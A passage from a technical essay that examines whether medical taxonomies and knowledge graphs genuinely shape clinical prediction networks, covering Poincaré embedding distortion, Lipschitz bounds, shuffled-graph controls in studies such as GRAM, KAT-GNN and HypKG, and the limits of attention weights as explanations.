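where sinh ρ = (e^ρ − e^(−ρ))/2. The factor sinh ρ / ρ is 1.18 when ρ is 1. It is 3.2 for points at a coordinate distance of 0.9 and 18.8 for points at 0.99. *RAP* (2026), which is about compressing hyperbolic representations, gives the same warning that flat distances become less accurate as the radius grows. The largest errors can therefore affect the most specific diagnoses, which tend to lie farthest out.

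The flat distances also depend on which point of the embedding lies at the centre, and the Poincaré loss does not determine this. If the whole embedding were shifted so that (0.9, 0) moved to the centre, the other point would be 5.20 from the centre, and the map would preserve that distance. The same two concepts could therefore enter the network 4.16 or 5.20 apart, although their distance in the ball does not change.

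John and colleagues state that the map preserves the embedding's hierarchical relationships. This is true in the sense that the map is reversible and keeps each concept's direction and distance from the centre. A network could in principle compute the hyperbolic distances from the flat coordinates, but its training does not require it to. Ganea and colleagues designed layers that compute inside the ball, which would avoid the problem, but the lung cancer models used ordinary layers.

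Distortion does not necessarily make predictions worse. When Yüzbaşı and Küçükarslan Yüzbaşı predicted economic growth in 141 countries from data on similar countries, the typical error was 2.216 with hyperbolic distances and 2.236 with flat ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But distortion does make the network harder to interpret, because the distances a developer inspects in the ball differ from those between the network's inputs.

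### Offsets and drugs

The model next adds an offset **δ**ᵢ to the mapped vector **x**ᵢ for each code i, so the later layers receive **x**ᵢ + **δ**ᵢ. Training sets the offsets using the lung cancer data, and can move codes closer together or farther apart in whatever way improves the predictions.

The distance between two codes becomes ‖(**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ) + (**δ**ᵢ − **δ**ⱼ)‖. If the mapped vectors are 1 apart and each offset has length 0.6, the new distance could be anything from 0 to 2.2. John and colleagues did not report how large the offsets were, so their results do not show whether the adjusted vectors still resemble the taxonomy. A developer with access to the model could easily check this by adding the offsets and listing each code's neighbours again.

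The SNOMED CT findings hierarchy omits drugs and a few diagnoses. The model gives these separate Euclidean vectors that it learns from random starting values, so inspecting the Poincaré embedding reveals nothing about them. Yet an inhaler prescription, for example, might be the most informative entry in the record of a smoker with undiagnosed lung disease.

### Averaging and token sequences

The ResNet averages the vectors of a patient's diagnoses. In a record with 20 diagnoses, replacing one diagnosis with another that is 4.16 away moves the average by only 4.16/20 = 0.21. Different records can also have the same average. A patient whose two diagnoses have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has an average of (0, 0), and so does a patient with (0, 1) and (0, −1). If their other inputs match, the ResNet must give both patients the same risk, although they have no diagnosis in common. Exact matches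 will be rare, but the three-dimensional embedding reduces all of a patient's diagnoses to an average of three numbers, so different records can still have similar averages.

An earlier experiment by the group, *External validation using clinical domain knowledge from the SNOMED medical terms hierarchy* (John, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2023), used averaged Poincaré vectors in simpler models to predict dementia in five databases. The vectors did not improve logistic regression, either on the database used to train the model or on the others. They did help gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, transfer better between a Dutch and a German database. The researchers suggested trying a transformer because it would not need the averaging step.

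The transformer in the lung cancer study receives each diagnosis code that occurred during the year as a separate item, or token, without dates. In each layer, it compares two tokens **a** and **b** with a dot product (W_Q **a**) · (W_K **b**), where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. This product can be strongly negative even when the tokens are close together. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are only 0.2 apart, but if both matrices drop the first coordinate and multiply the second by 10, the vectors become 1 and −1, and their product is −1. Each layer also mixes the tokens together, so after the first layer the distances between tokens no longer match the original distances between codes.

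The remaining layers multiply the vectors by more learned weights and apply nonlinear functions, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. These weights determine whether a diagnosis raises or lowers the predicted risk. In their 2024 comparison, John and colleagues tried ResNets with one to eight layers and transformers with two to four blocks.

### One embedding, two opposite predictors

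A taxonomy embedding exists before anyone chooses an outcome to predict. John and colleagues propose publishing theirs so that others can reuse it for other prediction problems. The distances in the frozen embedding would be the same in a model for lung cancer and a model for dementia, so they cannot show which diagnoses raise the risk of either disease.

In the following invented example, two models use the same vectors. Each calculates a score s from the second coordinate, x₂, and converts s to a probability with the logistic function.

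| Diagnosis | Vector | Chance of death, s = −10x₂ | Chance of survival, s = 10x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lung tumour | (1, 0.2) | 12% | 88% |
| Malignant lung tumour | (1, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Wrist fracture | (−1, 0.1) | 27% | 73% |

The two models rank the diagnoses in opposite orders, as they should. The fracture comes between the tumours in both rankings, even though the tumours are 0.2 apart and the fracture is about 2 from each. This is possible because neither model uses the first coordinate, which accounts for nearly all the distance between the fracture and the tumours.

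Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a general version of this for networks with two linear layers. Networks with the same internal vectors can compute different functions from input to output, and networks that compute the same function can have different internal vectors. They also trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its internal activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

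Internal similarities do reflect the task under some conditions. Braun and colleagues showed that, among two-layer linear networks that fit the data equally well, those with the smallest weights all have the same pattern of similarities, which depends only on the training data. The data also determine the pattern in networks that best tolerate random changes to their weights. Low error on new data and tolerance of noisy inputs do not determine the pattern. Ordinary training may favour small weights, so the similarities a network learns may be informative. But the Poincaré vectors in the lung cancer models are frozen, so favouring small weights could affect only the offsets and the later layers.

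Other work defends a link between geometry and function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two similar representations must also be functionally similar, where function means the information a representation makes available for a task. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) makes a related argument based on what a decoder, a simple model trained on the representation, can predict. These arguments are compatible with the tumour example, because its vectors contain the information needed to predict both death and survival. However, they concern the information that some predictor could extract from a whole representation, and explaining a prediction requires knowing which of that information a particular network used.

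### Interactions between codes

Distances are even less informative about combinations of codes. Suppose drug A and drug B each slightly raise the risk of serious bleeding, and that a doctor wants to know whether a model treats the combination as especially dangerous. Let the drugs' vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and for simplicity let the model add a patient's vectors instead of averaging them, giving (x₁, x₂). One possible model is

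s = −4 + x₁ + x₂

and another is

s = −4 + x₁ + x₂ + 3 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The last term is a single ReLU neuron, which is above 0 only when the patient takes both drugs. Both models predict a risk of 1.8% for a patient on neither drug and 4.7% for a patient on either one. For a patient on both, the first model predicts 12% and the second predicts 73%. Changing the 3 to −3 would lower the second model's prediction to 0.7%, making the combination appear protective.

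The drugs' vectors are 1.41 apart in all three models. A doctor who knew this distance and the prediction for each drug alone could not tell which model was in use. The lung cancer models have about 362 million pairs of inputs, and a network can learn a different interaction for each pair, as well as interactions among three or more inputs.

### When nearby inputs must have similar outputs

The best argument for inspecting distances is that many networks cannot change their output arbitrarily fast. A function f is Lipschitz continuous, with constant K, if

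‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v. If K is 2 for the score and two inputs are 0.1 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.2. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the constant for the logistic function is ¼, so the two predicted risks differ by at most 0.05, or five percentage points.

For the ResNet, it is possible to write the bound in terms of the distance that a developer would inspect. Suppose one of a patient's n diagnoses changes from i to j. On a common scale, the logarithmic map never increases the distance between two concepts. The offsets add at most the distance between them, and averaging divides the total by n. If K is the constant for the layers after averaging, then

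|change in score| ≤ (K/n) × (d(i, j) + ‖**δ**ᵢ − **δ**ⱼ‖)

where d(i, j) is the hyperbolic distance. If K and the difference between the offsets are both small, diagnoses that are close in the ball must have nearly interchangeable effects on the predicted risk. A developer could rely on this without understanding anything else about the network.

The bound limits how much the outputs for nearby inputs can differ, but inputs that are far apart may also produce the same output. A network whose output did not depend on diagnoses would satisfy the bound with K = 0, whatever the distances between them. The bound also limits only the difference between two predictions and does not explain either one.

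A small K is not always desirable, either. Suppose a patient's only diagnosis is a lung tumour, and the correct risk of death is 2% if it is benign and 60% if malignant. The corresponding scores are −3.9 and 0.4, a difference of 4.3. If the two inputs are 0.5 apart after the offsets, K must be at least 8.6 for the model to get both risks right. When the taxonomy places conditions with very different outlooks close together, an accurate model needs large offsets or a large K, and either one weakens the guarantee.

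### Why the bound is usually loose or unknown

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing K exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. A common shortcut is to calculate each layer's constant and multiply the constants together. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector.

The product can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is accurate only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

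A residual layer adds a correction to its input, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of the correction. If a ResNet has eight such layers and each correction has a constant of 1, the bound is 2⁸ = 256. If a patient has 20 diagnoses and one is replaced with another that is 0.1 away, the bound allows the score to change by up to 256 × 0.1/20 = 1.28, even with no offsets. A change that large would raise a predicted risk from 4% to 13%, though the actual change might be tiny.

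The same 2018 paper obtained extremely large bounds for AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and left open whether they were close to the true constant. Tighter methods exist, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) explains that many use a form of optimisation that is hard to apply to large networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gets tighter bounds by considering only a limited region of inputs. This would suit a clinical model, since developers care mainly about records that real patients could have.

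It is harder to bound how much a transformer's output can change when its input moves. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the standard form of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Attention weights depend on products of the input vectors, so when those vectors are long, a tiny movement can shift most of the weight from one diagnosis to another. A bound exists within a limited region, but it grows with the size of the input. One formula that Luo and colleagues review contains the factor n(n + 1)(‖x‖ + r)², where n is the number of tokens, ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input and r is the radius of the region. Going from 20 to 40 diagnoses raises n(n + 1) from 420 to 1,640. The logarithmic map also gives the longest vectors to the concepts farthest from the centre, so unless the network rescales its inputs, this bound is weakest for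 records with many highly specific diagnoses.

### What measurement would add

John and colleagues reported neither a Lipschitz constant nor the size of the offsets, so readers cannot calculate how much a short distance guarantees. A developer could estimate K for the ResNet by taking real records, replacing one diagnosis with a close neighbour and dividing the change in score by the change in the averaged vector. If the largest ratio were 4, K would be at least 4, and possibly higher because an untested record could give a larger ratio. Such an estimate could still be useful, since Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found simple lower bounds on K remarkably accurate across a range of networks and datasets.

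The same replacements would test whether the inspected distances predict the network's behaviour. The developer could plot the change in risk against the hyperbolic distance for thousands of pairs of diagnoses. If close pairs consistently produced small changes and distant pairs larger ones, distances would be a reasonable guide to how this network treats diagnoses, at least for this outcome and for similar records. If the plot showed no pattern, they would not be. For any one pair, though, the measured change in risk is more informative than the distance, because it comes from running the network.

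## Does the network depend on the medical knowledge in the graph?

In the lung cancer study, the best Poincaré embeddings of SNOMED CT slightly raised the AUROC of both networks. The networks may have used what SNOMED CT records about disease, in which case the taxonomy would be at least a partial guide to how they predict. But the gain could also have come from other changes that adding a graph makes to a model, some of which have nothing to do with medicine. To find out whether the medical content matters, researchers have to replace it with nonsense and see whether the predictions get worse.

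### Other reasons for a better score

A graph often adds parameters, such as a vector for every category above the diagnosis codes, and a model with more parameters can fit more patterns. An embedding made in advance also gives the network a starting point with a sensible scale. If it comes partly from patient records, it contains information from them as well as from the graph. In a graph neural network, which updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, additional links let information spread further, whatever the links mean.

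A graph can also help by smoothing, which means making the model treat several codes alike. Suppose ten rare codes each appear in ten different patients' records, and the true risk of some outcome is 10% for every code. An estimate from ten patients has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/10) = 0.095, almost as large as the risk itself. Pooling the ten codes gives 100 patients and a standard error of 0.03. Pooling works equally well if the codes are a random mixture of fractures, infections and skin complaints, as long as their true risks are similar.

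### Control graphs

A control graph has no medical meaning but otherwise resembles the real graph. The simplest kind has random links. A closer match keeps the real graph's structure but shuffles the codes among its positions. Wrist fracture might then replace viral pneumonia under "pneumonia". Every category keeps the same number of members, and the model keeps the same number of parameters.

Researchers can then train the same model with the real graph, with the control graph and with no graph. If the real graph does better than both alternatives, its medical content probably helps. If the control does as well as the real graph, and both do better than no graph, the gain comes from something other than the medical content. The model with no graph is necessary because a wrong graph can make predictions worse, so a real graph may do much better than the control while adding little to the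 model.

### How GRAM works

An early model that came with such a control was GRAM, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, designed to help with diagnoses that are rare in the training data. Each code and each category above it in the taxonomy has a basic vector **e**. The final vector for code i is a weighted average of its own basic vector and those of its ancestors:

**g**ᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ **e**ⱼ

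The sum runs over the code itself and all its ancestors, and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A small network scores each pair, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

f(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ) = **u** · tanh(W[**e**ᵢ; **e**ⱼ] + **b**)

αᵢⱼ = exp(f(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(f(**e**ᵢ, **e**ₖ))

Here [**e**ᵢ; **e**ⱼ] is the two vectors joined end to end, and the model learns **u**, W and **b** with the rest of the network. If bacterial pneumonia scores 1 with itself, 2 with "pneumonia" and 0 with "infectious disease of lung", the exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1. The weights are then 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so most of the final vector comes from "pneumonia".

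GRAM adds up the final vectors of the codes in each visit, applies a tanh function and passes the results to a recurrent network. A second version, GRAM+, uses GloVe to initialize the basic vectors. Choi and colleagues added the ancestors of each visit's codes to that visit before counting how often codes occur together, so that the categories would have starting vectors too.

### GRAM's plots and attention weights

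Choi and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that GRAM is interpretable. One was a set of t-SNE plots of 2,000 randomly chosen diseases, coloured by their broadest category in the taxonomy. The diseases grouped clearly by category in the plots for GRAM and GRAM+, and much less clearly in the plots for models without the taxonomy.

The formula makes such groups likely from the start. If viral and bacterial pneumonia have the same weights, they share 76% of their final vectors. If their basic vectors are 2 apart, their final vectors are only 0.24 × 2 = 0.48 apart. Bacterial pneumonia and wrist fracture would move closer in the same way if they had the same ancestors. The model with random ancestors could therefore have had its own groups, which a plot coloured by the real categories would not reveal.

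The other evidence was the attention weights for four diagnoses in the heart failure prediction model. For unspecified high blood pressure, which is very common in the data, most of the weight was on the diagnosis's own vector. For a rare kind of collapsed lung with only five siblings, most of the weight was on the highest ancestor. For a rare jaw disorder with 139 siblings, more of the weight was on the parent, whose vector can be trained on data from all those siblings. The need for a flu vaccination, a common code with 103 siblings, had a similar pattern but with slightly more weight on its own vector.

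These patterns make statistical sense, since a code with little data should draw on a category with more. But Choi and colleagues explain them by how common a code is and how many siblings it has, and both can stay the same in a medically meaningless graph. The attention weights are also the same for every patient once training ends, because they depend only on the basic vectors. They describe how GRAM builds its representation of a disease and cannot explain why one patient has a higher risk than another. Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether attention can ever explain a prediction.

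### GRAM with random ancestors

Choi and colleagues built a control, RandomDAG, by giving each diagnosis five ancestors picked at random from the same taxonomy, multi-level CCS. They also tested a plain recurrent network, the same network with GloVe starting vectors (RNN+), and a network that replaced each code with its parent. They kept the number of parameters similar across models. The heart failure data covered 30,727 patients, of whom 3,408 developed the condition.

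| Model | AUROC, 10% of training data | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.845 |
| RandomDAG | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.823 |
| Plain network | 0.781 | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| RNN+ | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.834 |
| Codes replaced by parents | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

GRAM did best, and RandomDAG, which uses random ancestors, did worse than the plain network, which uses none. GRAM's added components alone therefore do not explain its advantage, which is good evidence that the choice of ancestors matters. The size of the benefit is less clear. With all the data, GRAM was 0.022 ahead of RandomDAG but only 0.014 ahead of the plain network. With a tenth of the data, starting from GloVe vectors produced about 70% of GRAM's gain without any taxonomy.

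RandomDAG differs from the real taxonomy in structure as well as in medical content. In a taxonomy, siblings share all their ancestors. If the program draws five ancestors separately for each code, hardly any two codes share all five, and every category contains a different mix of unrelated diseases. A shuffled taxonomy would have kept the nested groups and might have done less damage.

The second task was to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. The table shows how often the correct category was among the model's top 20 predictions on MIMIC-III, with the categories sorted by how common they are.

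| Model | Rarest fifth | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM+ | 6.7% | 17.9% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 62.7% |
| GRAM | 5.6% | 10.2% | 19.4% | 23.0% | 63.6% |
| Codes replaced by parents | 5.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 63.9% |
| Plain network | 4.5% | 7.3% | 18.0% | 23.7% | 62.4% |
| RandomDAG | 3.3% | 7.1% | 13.5% | 15.1% | 44.9% |

Replacing codes with their parents cut the number of different inputs from 4,893 to 526 and beat GRAM+ in the two most common bands. On a larger dataset from Sutter Health, a Californian healthcare provider, it beat GRAM+ in the three most common bands. It also beat the version of GRAM without GloVe in all ten bands across the two datasets. Replacement uses the taxonomy too, so these results support the value of medical grouping. But the parent codes have ordinary vectors that start from random values, so most of the benefit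 did not require attention over ancestors or an embedding arranged like the taxonomy.

The real taxonomy had a further advantage on this task because the categories to be predicted came from another version of CCS. Grouping the inputs by CCS makes it easier to predict a CCS group, even if a different classification would be just as useful to doctors. The gain was smaller for heart failure, which is a fairer test.

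### Is agreement with the taxonomy necessary for accuracy?

Choi and colleagues infer from the plots and scores that medically meaningful representations are "necessary for predictive models to cope with data insufficiency". Their results do not support so strong a claim. They use the RNN+ plot to show what happens without medical knowledge, yet RNN+ was slightly better than GRAM+ on the most common diagnoses in the Sutter data (49.6% against 49.0%) and close to it for heart failure. GRAM+ was clearly better on rarer diagnoses, but it differs from the plain network in its ancestors, its attention and its starting vectors. Any of these could have produced that advantage, and the tidy plot could be a side effect.

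The plots also show that patient records alone can produce interpretable vectors, contrary to the related claim that they cannot. Choi and colleagues point out that skip-gram, trained on visits without the taxonomy, produced the most structured plot among the baselines. They did not test skip-gram's vectors in a predictor. ADORE, the later model that can split a taxonomy's categories, matched the taxonomy less closely than GRAM did and predicted slightly better.

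### Random links in KAT-GNN

*KAT-GNN* (Lin, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether extra links help regardless of what they mean. The study predicted coronary artery disease in 53,567 people who had cardiac check-ups in Taiwan. Each patient's record becomes a graph that links visits to the diagnoses made at them, with a second graph for laboratory results. The researchers added links between diagnoses, or between laboratory tests, that SNOMED CT places close together. As controls, they added the same number of random links and, separately, links between items that often occur together in the records.

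| Links added | Diagnoses, AUROC | Diagnoses, AUPRC | Measurements, AUROC | Measurements, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.756 | 0.307 | 0.923 | 0.671 |
| Random | 0.759 | 0.320 | 0.923 | 0.655 |
| SNOMED CT | 0.765 | 0.324 | 0.924 | 0.665 |
| Occurring together | 0.760 | 0.316 | 0.924 | 0.674 |

For diagnoses, SNOMED CT links did better than random ones on both AUROC and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve), and the differences were statistically significant over 30 training runs. But random links produced about a third of the gain in AUROC and three-quarters of the gain in AUPRC, and they did about as well as links based on real patterns in the records. Lin and colleagues are right that density alone does not explain the improvement, but it does explain much of it.

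For measurements, the choice of links made almost no difference to AUROC, and SNOMED CT links lowered AUPRC compared with adding none. The medical knowledge therefore helped mainly with diagnoses, which are much weaker predictors here than laboratory results. The comparison with random links also slightly favours SNOMED CT, because the researchers chose the best of six amounts of SNOMED CT links (3% of all possible pairs for diagnoses) and tested random links only at that amount.

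It is also unclear which links the researchers added. Their published formula measures the distance between two concepts by the depth of their most specific shared ancestor, and they link the pairs with the smallest values. Depth normally means the number of steps down from the top of the hierarchy. By that definition, the two pneumonias have a large value because their shared ancestor, "pneumonia", is a specific category, while tobacco dependence and COPD have a small one because they share only "disease". The rule would then link the least similar pairs. The researchers' program may well count depth the other way, but that needs checking before anyone relies on the result.

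### Shuffled vectors in HypKG

*HypKG* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes the most revealing control, though for a different purpose. The researchers started from a biomedical knowledge graph with 2.4 million entities and used ComplEx to turn the relevant part into vectors of 128 numbers. A transformer then adjusted these vectors using patient records and predicted 25 conditions in MIMIC-III. In a second dataset of 7,780 stroke patients, it predicted later cognitive impairment.

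Xie and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the hospital codes to test how much the model depended on matching codes to the right entities. In a separate test, they replaced the vectors with random ones.

| Input | MIMIC-III, AUROC | Stroke patients, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the graph | 0.843 | 0.674 |
| Shuffled vectors | 0.832 | 0.654 |
| Random vectors | 0.784 | 0.563 |
| One-hot codes, best simpler model | 0.832 | 0.650 |

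Compared with random vectors, the graph's vectors raised the AUROC by 0.059 on MIMIC-III and 0.111 on the stroke data. About four-fifths of each gain remained after shuffling. Xie and colleagues present the small loss as a strength because it means the model tolerates matching errors. But if the shuffle moved most of the vectors, it also means that most of the gain did not depend on matching each disease to its own vector. The random vectors may just have had a scale or spread that made training harder.

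The last row supports this interpretation. A support vector machine and boosted decision trees, both using one-hot codes and no graph, did about as well as the model with shuffled vectors. The medical content of the graph seems to add about 0.01 to the AUROC on MIMIC-III and 0.02 on the stroke data. Replacing the ComplEx graph embedding with TransE had an even smaller effect, lowering the AUROC by 0.001 on MIMIC-III and 0.002 on the stroke data.

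### Larger graphs and selective imports

Other studies vary how much of the graph a model receives, which is a weaker test. In *GraphCare*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) built a graph for each patient from facts that GPT-4 listed about each condition, procedure and drug, and from links in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. On MIMIC-III, their model predicted death with an AUROC of 0.703, against 0.615 for the best existing model they tested. Performance rose as they increased the share of the graph they kept from none to all of it.

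A larger graph contains more medical facts, but it also has more links and more nodes, each with a vector from a language model that has already learned a great deal about medicine. Jiang and colleagues also set the initial attention weights by comparing each node's name with phrases such as "terminal condition". Removing that step lowered the AUROC for death only from 0.703 to 0.695, but that test kept the language model's vectors. Even the links contain hints about the task, because they prompted GPT-4 for relationships that would help with predictions such as mortality. In one patient's graph, lung cancer was linked to a node called "mortality". Shuffling the full graph's links would show how much the stated relationships add, because the graph's size and text vectors would stay the same.

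Chen, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Import What You Need*, let the model decide at each visit whether to use outside knowledge. It can add a summary vector to the patient's codes, attach a small piece of a knowledge graph, or do nothing. Training rewards each choice by

r = λ₁(L_without − L_with) − λ₂ × (nodes added / nodes in the visit)

where L is the prediction loss, and the second term applies only when the model attaches part of the graph. If λ₁ is 1, λ₂ is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.46, and the model adds 3 nodes to a visit with 12, the reward is 0.04 − 0.025 = 0.015.

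The reward measures whether an import helped with a particular visit, which an overall score cannot do. But it compares the import only with no import. A summary vector shifts all the codes in a visit by the same amount, and this could lower the loss even if the summary described the wrong disease. Replacing the summary with one for an unrelated condition, while keeping everything else fixed, would test for that.

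### The ICD hierarchy and transfer between hospitals

ICD codes contain part of the ICD taxonomy, since the first characters of a code identify its group. In *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave each code in a transformer additional vectors for its broader groups, such as S, S7 and S72 for a thigh fracture coded S72.001A. In a second model, they linked each code to its broader groups in a graph of diagnoses that occur together. They tried every combination of the three levels on two tasks in MIMIC-IV. The AUROC was significantly higher than without the hierarchy in 26 of 28 comparisons. For readmission, it rose from 0.681 to as much as 0.692 in the transformer and from 0.699 to 0.711 in the graph model.

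The 28 comparisons reuse four baselines and the same patients, so their consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. They also all compare a hierarchy with no hierarchy, so they do not separate the effect of the groups' meaning from the effect of sharing vectors or adding links. Giving each code a false prefix, while keeping the group sizes the same, would separate these effects.

Thukral and colleagues use the embeddings to argue that the meaning of the groups is responsible. In the graph model, the average cosine similarity of codes with the same first two characters rose from 0.286 to 0.357 when they added all three levels. But it also rose from 0.267 to 0.344 among codes in the same chapter with different first characters, so the gap between closely and more distantly related codes shrank from 0.019 to 0.013. A general rise in similarity among all codes would produce much the same result,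 and false groups would also make their members more similar.

Transfer to new hospitals is a more demanding test, because hospitals may record the same illness under different codes, and a taxonomy should help connect those codes. Thukral and colleagues froze the models and trained only a new final layer on eICU, a database from more than 200 US hospitals. In the graph model, the hierarchy raised the AUROC from 0.565 to as much as 0.587. In the transformer, only the broadest level of the hierarchy helped, raising the AUROC from 0.565 to 0.571.

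John and colleagues were motivated by the same idea in their early work on predicting dementia with Poincaré vectors. They imagined applying a model that relies on heart failure, depression and COPD to a patient elsewhere whose record has slightly different codes for similar conditions. A doctor could recognise the similarity and still use the model, and they hoped an embedding could do the same. With gradient boosting, the vectors did transfer better than ordinary codes. The medical knowledge in the hierarchy might explain this, but averaging thousands of codes into a short vector also removes details peculiar to one database, which could help transfer even if the hierarchy were wrong. The study did not include a shuffled hierarchy, which would have tested this.

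### Corrupting the graph after training

All the controls so far involve training a new model. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) instead trained models with the real graph, froze them, and then corrupted every link. Some of the models answered multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts, and others recommended films or music. None were medical. The table gives accuracy for one question-answering model and AUROC, as a percentage, for one film recommender.

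| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a separate model) | 53.4 | 62.0 | 91.3 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 | 97.5 |
| Relations swapped between links | 53.4 | 67.3 | 97.5 |
| Least plausible relation on each link | 52.2 | 67.6 | 97.5 |
| Links moved to other entities | 52.2 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 | 90.2 |
| Relations chosen by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 | 97.3 |

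Corrupting the graph hardly affected accuracy on OpenBookQA. With only ten links left in the graph, the model still scored 67.6%, compared with 62.0% for a model that never had a graph. Its advantage must have come mostly from its design or training, not from the facts available when it answered. On CommonsenseQA, all four simple kinds of corruption removed the entire gain, so that model did depend on the original graph. The film recommender did not need correct relations, but it lost about two-thirds of its gain when links led to the wrong entities.

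For the result in the last row, Raman and colleagues trained a program to choose implausible relations that still led the model to correct answers. The resulting graph preserved more than half of the gain on CommonsenseQA, so a graph that makes little sense to people can still help the model. But the program had received feedback about the answers, so its graph may contain useful signals that people cannot read. The result therefore does not show that the model did not use the graph.

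### Human ratings of explanation paths

The question-answering model also highlights the path through the graph that received the most attention, which its designers offer as an explanation. Raman and colleagues took 30 correctly answered questions from each of the two question sets and asked three people whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question. One question asked what kind of cards a man chose when he did not want to print them. The original graph linked "print" to its antonym "handwritten", which the raters found sensible. In the corrupted graph, the same link had the relation "not desires", and the raters rejected it.

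Raters gave most paths low scores for plausibility even before the graph was corrupted, although the answers were right. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense on both question sets, and 0.08 and 0.11 for relevance. After corruption, the score for making sense fell to 0.20 on OpenBookQA but barely changed on CommonsenseQA, at 0.35, and relevance stayed near 0.1. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, so small differences mean little.

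### What may carry over to clinical models

A language model has learned many everyday facts from text, which may be why some of these models hardly needed ConceptNet. A clinical network that receives only codes starts without this kind of knowledge. It can learn about common diagnoses from patient records but not much about rare ones, so a taxonomy could matter more for this network, as GRAM's results on rarer diagnoses suggest. A taxonomy with only "is a" links has no different relations to swap, so the relevant result is the one for moving links to other entities, which varied a great deal between tasks and models.

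A developer could apply the same method to a trained clinical network by shuffling the embedding vectors among the codes and measuring the AUROC again. If the AUROC hardly changed, the network would not depend much on those vectors. A large fall would be harder to interpret, because a network can use a vector merely as a label. Suppose high blood pressure is (1, 0) and wrist fracture is (0, 1), and the network has learned a large weight for the first coordinate. Exchanging the vectors after training would ruin its predictions. But a network trained with the exchanged vectors would learn a large weight for the second coordinate and do as well as the original. The trained network would depend on the vectors even though their arrangement contained no useful medical knowledge. To test whether the arrangement helps, the developer has to shuffle the vectors before training.

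### What a sound control needs

The lung cancer study did not test a shuffled taxonomy, and its Poincaré embeddings had at most 100 dimensions, fewer than the ordinary embeddings it compared them with. A smaller embedding has fewer numbers to learn for each code, which can reduce overfitting when an outcome is as rare as lung cancer. The improvement might therefore come from the embedding's size, its fixed starting values or the medical knowledge in SNOMED CT.

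A better comparison would keep the 100-dimensional Poincaré embedding but shuffle which diagnosis gets which vector. The vectors would have the same lengths and the same distances from one another, and only their assignment to diagnoses would be wrong. It would be best to swap vectors only between diagnoses that are about equally common and equally deep in the taxonomy. Otherwise a very common diagnosis could land in a group of rare ones and change how much training data there is for that group.

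The shuffled model needs to be trained from scratch, including its offsets, and tuned as thoroughly as the real one. Several shuffles and several seeds are necessary, since one shuffle may be unusually harmful or happen to keep some related codes together. The comparison should also include two 100-dimensional versions without the taxonomy, one starting from random values and the other from vectors trained on the same patient records. It would also help to report results separately for patients whose records consist mainly of rare codes, and for a second database, because the taxonomy can help most there. If the shuffled embedding also raised the ResNet's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.72, the medical content of SNOMED CT could not be the reason for the improvement.

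## Can attention, graph paths or attribution scores show which inputs drove a prediction?

Control graphs test whether medical knowledge improves a model's predictions across many patients. A doctor treating one patient usually wants to know which entries in that patient's record produced the predicted risk. Developers commonly offer three answers: attention weights, which the network computes as it runs; paths through a knowledge graph, which connect the patient's conditions to the predicted disease; and attribution scores, which divide the prediction among the inputs. Clinicians can read all three, but each can misrepresent in its own way how the model reached its prediction.

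### What an attention weight measures

In a simple attention layer, the network has a vector **h**ᵢ for each item in the record and combines these vectors into a weighted sum:

**c** = Σ αᵢ**h**ᵢ

The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the rest of the patient's record, whereas GRAM's weights are the same for every patient. A weight of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that an input accounts for 70% of the prediction.

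An item's effect on the prediction depends on its vector and the later layers as well as its attention weight. Suppose a patient's COPD has a weight of 0.7 and their tobacco dependence 0.3, and the last layer turns the two vectors into 0.1 and 2. COPD then adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the score, while tobacco dependence adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, over eight times as much. If the last layer turned the second vector into −2 instead, tobacco dependence would lower the predicted risk, even though its weight would still be 0.3.

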